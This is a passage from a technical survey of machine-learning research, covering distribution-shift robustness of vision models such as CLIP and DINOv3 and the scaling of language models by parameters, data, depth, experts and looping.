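More data of the same kind does not raise effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line. Data from other sources sometimes helped. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.2 points below it.

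Typical ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the original CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP's developers had already found that architecture and size did not affect its robustness. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions and its training loss. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences in turn in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

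They first recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained one ResNet-50 on these images with that text as captions, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, well below CLIP's, so the captions had not made the model more robust.

Next they removed most of the language from the training. They took a network trained on 15 million Flickr images without their captions and fine-tuned it on the images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on the same collection with full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that the source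 of the images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's advantage.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image network on each of six data sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. When plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the models' accuracy followed the same line on ImageNetV2 but different lines on other test sets. Training on Shutterstock data gave the best results on sketches, and training on Reddit data gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

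A model trained on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a large web collection, had a line between those of models trained on 15 million images from each source alone. Training on all 30 million images left the line almost unchanged, so the model was still less robust than one trained on 15 million images from the better source. The image network was always a ResNet-50, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger network could make better use of both sources.

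Near-copies of the test images cannot alone explain why training on web data helps. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

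Miller and colleagues also found tests where the linear trend does not hold. On Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tumour slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. This rose to 0.93 when the noise varied along the same directions as the images. Noise of equal strength in every direction has its largest relative effect in the directions where photographs barely vary, as in the theory of covariate shift.

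Pretraining can change the line that relates a model's accuracy on familiar data to its accuracy on new data. Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, but with higher accuracy on both kinds of data. On photographs from wildlife cameras, pretrained models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

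In some cases the trend reverses. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one. The range of accuracies was narrow, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. These showed the reversal clearly. Both accuracies rose together at first, then accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the familiar ones kept rising. They found inverse patterns on four of five other data sets, including Waterbirds.

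They argue that earlier studies missed this because they compared finished models of different architectures. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared from their data. Size cannot have caused the reversal, since each network kept the same architecture throughout. Anyone who selects the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, a common practice, would miss the models that work best at the new hospital.

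Model size may matter when the training labels contain errors. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, on satellite images with noisy labels and a feature that misleads on the test data, networks with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data. The usual positive trend returned with clean labels. It also held with noisy labels if training stopped before the networks had fitted them exactly. A model needs enough capacity to fit wrong labels, so in this setting enlarging it past the interpolation threshold could raise its accuracy on familiar data but lower it on new data.

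A single line also fits poorly when a plot includes very different kinds of models. In *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), ordinary vision models and vision-language models followed two separate lines on four shifted tests. A vision-language model can therefore be less accurate than an ordinary vision model on ImageNet but more accurate on the shifted images. For both kinds together, the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet predicted its accuracy on the shifted images better than its ImageNet accuracy did. By this measure, mistaking a husky for a wolf is less severe than mistaking it for a lorry.

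People often have no labels for the new images, so they cannot check which pattern applies. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy from unlabelled images, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted test sets. Most methods worked on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

### Current vision models

Newer models have much lower error than those used to fit the original lines. The DINOv3 family of vision models ranges from 22 million parameters in 12 layers to 7 billion in 40, according to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). In *DINOv3* (2025), a linear classifier on the largest model's features reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 81.4% on ImageNetV2. The best network in the 2019 replication reached 82.9% and 72.2%.

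Most of this gain follows the old trend. The straight line from 2019, extended to 88.4%, gives 77.9% on the new images, which would put DINOv3 3.5 points above it. A probit line through the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues list in their main results gives about 80%, which would put DINOv3 only 1.6 points above it. Both figures are extrapolations, because no model in the replication reached 88.4%.

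The change on ImageNet-R is far larger. DINOv3's error is 8.9%, compared with 58.7% for the ResNet-152 of 2020. DINOv3 also scored 13 points higher on ObjectNet than its predecessor, DINOv2. These models differ in training data and methods as well as size, so the gains cannot be attributed to parameter count alone. It is also unclear what counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on web images, which include many drawings. Researchers have started to build tests specifically for such models, including *LAION-C* (2025).

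In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary image edit, such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness. They found that the models' features were generally not robust to these edits, and that classifiers using those features became less accurate. They improved robustness by fine-tuning the models, without making them less useful for other tasks. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 84 CLIP models in which the architecture of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

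## Language models of different size and depth

The largest DINOv3 network has 7 billion parameters, a modest size for a language model. Despite their size, language models usually have far fewer parameters than training examples. They learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it, so every token in the training text is a labelled example. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its ratio p/n is 0.05, the same as for a quartic curve fitted to 100 points.

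### Twenty tokens per parameter

Developers choose a model's size with the help of scaling laws, formulas that predict test loss from the number of parameters p and the number of training tokens n. The loss is the cross-entropy of the next token, measured here in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the rule behind Chinchilla from this law:

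loss = E + A/p^α + B/n^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because no predictor can always guess the next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training text.

Training takes about 6pn arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less text. If the two exponents are equal, the loss is lowest at

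n/p = (B/A)^(1/α)

With α = 0.35 and B = 2.85A, this gives 20 tokens per parameter at every budget.

*Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes how Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law in 2020 that favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. GPT-3 and Gopher were accordingly trained on only one to two tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the law was wrong because it was extrapolated from the early part of training runs that had not converged. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 using more than 400 training runs, then tested the correction by training Chinchilla, which did better than much larger models trained with the same amount of computation.

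The best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on the experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates stay near 22 across model sizes, but in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) the best ratio falls as models grow.

The rule also covers only the cost of training. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users may train one on far more text than the rule recommends. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of released and published models up to July 2025. Active parameters are those the model uses to process any one token.

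| Model | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.38 trillion | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2-7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 | 554 |
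| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |

The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. In models whose weights anyone can download, the number of training tokens per active parameter grew about 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading commercial laboratories do not publish their parameter counts.

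### How much a language model can store

Comparing parameters with tokens is only a rough test of whether a model could fit its text exactly, because much of any text is predictable. A better test compares the information the parameters can hold with the information in the text that the model cannot predict. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured how much information the parameters can hold by training models on random strings.

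Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a string 704 bits. If a trained model could encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, it must have memorised the difference. Each model trained for a million steps on data sets of many sizes, and the researchers added up the memorised bits. For each model, the total rose with the size of the data set and then levelled off. They took the highest total as the model's capacity.

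The amount stored by one eight-layer model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings. That is 3.65 bits per parameter, and the figure for the whole family was about 3.6. At a width of 128, models with one, two, four and eight layers all stored between 3.5 and 3.9 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Under the memorisation theorems, a deep network can use fewer weights by storing more digits in each one, but these trained networks did not do so.

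At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits (450 megabytes), enough for 5.1 million of the random strings, or 327 million random tokens. The model's file takes up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

Ordinary text carries less information per token. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) estimates E at 1.57 nats per token, or about 2.3 bits, for a collection of educational web pages. At that rate, the billion-parameter model could memorise the unpredictable part of 1.6 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule it would train on 20 billion tokens, so it could store at most 8% of their unpredictable part. At Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters, the share is below 0.1%. These models are under-parameterised in that they could not reproduce their training text even if they were trained to do so.

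The figure of 3.6 is an extrapolation from much smaller models, and other experiments give lower ones:

- *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that each model saw 1,000 times. Rounding the weights to 4 bits after training cut this to 0.7.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and obtains 0.78.
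- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they stored at least 2 bits each.

All four are controlled training runs. A lower capacity strengthens the conclusion that language models are under-parameterised. Capacity also depends on the mixture of training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, when seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in training.

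### From memorising to generalising

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 64-token passages of web text, after removing duplicates. A model can compress such a passage because it has learned English, so they counted only the bits it saved beyond what a reference model trained on much more text saved.

On small data sets, the models memorised as much as they could. Test loss rose as the information in the data set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. As the loss fell, the models memorised less of each passage. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common. This is double descent with the model fixed and the data growing, as in linear regression. Past the peak, where test loss falls, the models are under-parameterised.

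They also checked the theory on larger models by testing whether one can tell from a passage's loss that it was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means guessing. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, their formula predicted a score of 0.95 after training on 1.2 billion tokens and 0.55 after 10.9 billion, and the measured scores were 0.96 and 0.55. At 10.9 billion tokens, only seven per parameter, the average passage was already almost impossible to identify. The experiment excluded duplicates, so passages that occur many times in the training text may be easier to identify.

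### Why scaling curves seldom have a peak

A peak in test error requires a model that can only just fit its training data. By the calculation above, that happens at about 1.6 tokens per parameter, and only if training repeats the text often enough to fill the model's capacity. Scaling studies mostly use more tokens per parameter than this and train on the text about once. GPT-3 was close to this ratio, but a single pass kept it from memorising most of its training text.

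A language model that makes a single pass over its data predicts every token before training on it, so its training loss is practically a test loss. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* adds that regularisation, including early stopping, may be another reason language models show no peak, and that scaling studies of vision transformers do not find one either.

The smooth power laws of language models therefore describe how error falls on the under-parameterised side of the peak. Morris and colleagues found the peak in transformers trained on small repeated data sets, and Nakkiran and colleagues found it in transformers trained to translate. A developer who ran out of text and trained a billion-parameter model many times on the same 1.6 billion tokens would move towards the peak.

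### More layers with the same number of parameters

The Chinchilla law includes a model's total parameter count p but not how those parameters are arranged. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) tested whether the arrangement matters by training families of models with equal parameter counts and different depths.

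A transformer layer has an attention part, which collects information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Petty and colleagues added layers while keeping the parameter count constant by narrowing the feed-forward parts, and they did not change the width of the attention parts. They trained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text. The table compares perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity ratio of 2 is a loss difference of 0.69 nats.

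| Parameters | Best depth | Perplexity with one layer, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 layers | 1.59 |
| 134 million | 12 layers | 1.86 |
| 374 million | 24 layers | 1.99 |

Most of the improvement in perplexity came from the first few layers. Going from one layer to two helped greatly, but going from two to four helped much less. Perplexity began to rise again when the feed-forward blocks became narrower than their input vectors.

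Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on four tasks whose test sentences combine familiar pieces in new ways. In COGS, the model translates a sentence into a logical formula. The word "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training but as an object in the test, or the test might nest clauses more deeply than any training sentence. COGS-vf uses the same sentences but a simpler notation for the formulas. In GeoQuery, the model turns questions about American geography into database queries, and in the fourth task it turns active sentences into passive ones.

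Deeper models generally did better on these out-of-distribution tests. The advantage remained when Petty and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, and again when they compared models with equal loss on the fine-tuning data, so better language modelling does not fully explain it. The benefit of added depth levelled off at four to six layers on COGS and two to four on COGS-vf and GeoQuery, whatever the parameter count. The results for passive sentences were more erratic.

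The gain on COGS also came almost entirely from handling familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest of the largest models systematically failed on new structures such as deeper nesting. Layers run one after another, so training time rises in proportion to depth, and Petty and colleagues recommend models shallower than usual. However, their largest models had 374 million parameters, and the best depth was still rising with model size.

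### Width and depth as separate terms

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, replaced the single term for model size with one term for width W and one for depth L:

loss = E + a/W^0.98 + b/L^1.2 + c/n^0.30

The exponents come from a fit to about 200 training runs reconstructed from the Chinchilla study. The fitted losses differed from the measured ones by 0.4% on average. The exponent for depth is uncertain by about 0.3. If it is close to 1, doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depth can remove.

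This roughly agrees with the ordinary scaling law. A transformer's parameter count p is about 12W²L, excluding the token tables. If both size exponents are 1 and p is fixed, the loss is lowest when a/W is twice b/L, so the best depth grows in proportion to width. The parameter count then grows as W³, and the size-dependent loss falls as p^(−1/3), an exponent close to the 0.35 behind the rule of 20.

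It is less clear why depth helps so slowly, since it can save exponentially many units in the sawtooth network. Liu and colleagues studied this in Pythia, a family of released models. In a version with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the internal state of 99.6% of tokens by small and similar amounts. In deeper versions, each layer changed it less, and successive changes were largely unrelated. This is what one would expect if the layers all roughly estimated the same correction, rather than building on one another's results as the sawtooth's layers do. Averaging L independent estimates reduces the mean squared error in proportion to 1/L.

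Small residual networks trained to imitate a deeper one produced the same 1/L pattern, but so did some networks that followed a smooth path but had not finished training. The evidence for averaging in language models is therefore good but indirect. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that this evidence does not explain why the layers behave alike, and looks for the reason in the attention mechanism.

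In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026), increasing a model's depth from 12 to 18 layers lowered the loss more per added parameter than widening it from 768 to 1,152 units. The paper warns against reading this as a general preference for depth. On a different kind of problem, planning delivery routes, *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that a transformer with 42 narrow layers and 9 million parameters beat two wide ones, one with 6 layers and 21 million parameters and the other with 12 layers and 41.5 million.

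In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. At about 7 billion parameters, their 64-layer model had a higher loss (2.417 nats) than their model with 32 wider layers (2.298). At a fixed width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32, so the parameters added by extra layers made the model slightly worse. They attribute this to training signals that fade as they travel back to the early layers.

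I would not, on this evidence, call GPT-3's 96 layers a mistake, as their extrapolation implies.

Each configuration had a single random seed. All configurations used the same learning rate, which may have suited the shallower models better. The paper also gives two different parameter counts for the 64-layer model.

Part of the difficulty with very deep models is training them. In *Step by Step Network*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2025) observe that ordinary image networks stop improving at around 100 layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and in a 482-layer network the original input soon made up almost none of that total early in training. When they changed the design so that part of the input bypassed the early layers, adding layers helped again.

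### Depth for long chains of steps

Depth can help greatly on particular problems even when average loss doesn't show it. Suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, and a model has to state their order after the last move. Each move acts on the result of the earlier ones, so the answer depends on all of them. Combining the moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, reduces 64 moves to one in only six rounds. A transformer layer works on all positions at once, so it is well suited to carrying out one round.

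Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough for n moves, where the brackets mean rounding up. (Here n is the length of one input, not the number of training samples.) By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 moves and 80 layers can handle 262,144. The theorem covers every regular language, the class of patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise.

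Similarly, they prove that 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. 32 layers are therefore enough for 128 points, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million for 128 points.

Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any power of the input length n to compensate. Writing out intermediate steps, as reasoning models do, can also help, but the number of steps has to grow faster than log n.

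These are theorems about expressivity, so Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on a version of the cup problem, with 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves. They recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate, and kept the best run for each size. The lines they fitted to the results give:

| Layers | Width | Approximate parameters | Moves tracked |
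|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 19 million | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 75 million | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 38 million | 55 |
| 24 | 512 | 75 million | 313 |

Parameter counts are calculated with the usual formula, 12W²L, where W is the model's width and L is its number of layers. Of two models with 75 million parameters each, one can handle sequences ten times as long as the other. If the trend for width continued that far, a six-layer model would need a width of about 700 trillion to track 313 moves.

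The test sequences were no longer than the training sequences, so the experiment measures what depth lets a model learn but doesn't test whether the model can handle longer sequences. Petty and colleagues came closer to testing this with deeper nesting, and found that additional layers hardly helped. A model can have enough layers to solve longer problems and still learn a rule that works only on shorter ones.

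### Models that use a fraction of their parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The computation per token depends on the number of parameters used, while the file size depends on the total.

The amount a mixture-of-experts model stores depends much more on its total parameter count than on the number of parameters it uses per token. In the controlled runs of *Physics of Language Models*, a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters per token, yet an ordinary model with the same total stored only 1.3 times as much. At 2 bits per parameter, an ordinary model with a billion parameters stores 2 billion bits. A 32-expert model of the same size would use 88 million parameters per token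 and store about 1.5 billion bits, nearly nine times as much as an ordinary model with 88 million parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models with 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts that they cannot work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of parameter count (R² of 0.91). Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explained accuracy better than active parameter count did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

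Li also found no clear improvement over time in how much models of a given size know, although newer small models match much larger old ones on general benchmarks. Better training can apparently give a model of the same size more skill, but not many more isolated facts. These models differ in their training text as well as their size, and larger ones are often trained on more text, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size as the controlled runs can. The comparison is also imprecise, because estimates of a model's size from its answers have a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction.

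### Models that use their parameters more than once

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much this helps in 116 controlled training runs. Every model applied 20 layers to each token. In the ordinary models, all 20 were different. The looped models had two separate layers at the start, then a shared block that ran two, four or eight times, then two separate layers at the end. Models of equal width therefore needed almost the same computation per token but had different numbers of parameters.

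They fitted the Chinchilla law with p replaced by an effective count:

effective parameters = (parameters used once) + k^0.46 × (parameters in the loop)

where k is the number of loops. An exponent of 1 would make each repetition as good as a new block, and an exponent of 0 would make it worthless. At 0.46, a block that runs four times counts as 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion. For a fixed training budget, looping therefore raised the loss, by 0.05 to 0.08 nats with four loops. The gap was still 0.06 in a pair of models trained with about 20 times as much computation.

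Giving the loops two parallel channels for passing on information raised the exponent to 0.65. Training only on the last few loops, a common shortcut, lowered it to 0.38, even though it also lowered the loss by allowing more training text.

Looped models look better when compared by parameter count. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, these models matched released models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Using 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as using 5.6 billion once, so looping saves memory but not computation. The looped and released models also differ in training data.

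In their controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped models did much better on tasks that require combining several facts. Schwethelm and colleagues, working at a much smaller scale, found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems or simple reasoning tasks, and they consider the question unresolved.

In principle, looping could also remove the limit on input length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that one fixed set of weights can track any number of moves if the number of loops grows with log n. Trained models have not yet come close to this. In *Parcae* (2026), looped models matched ordinary ones up to twice their size, but the benefit of running more loops at test time levelled off.
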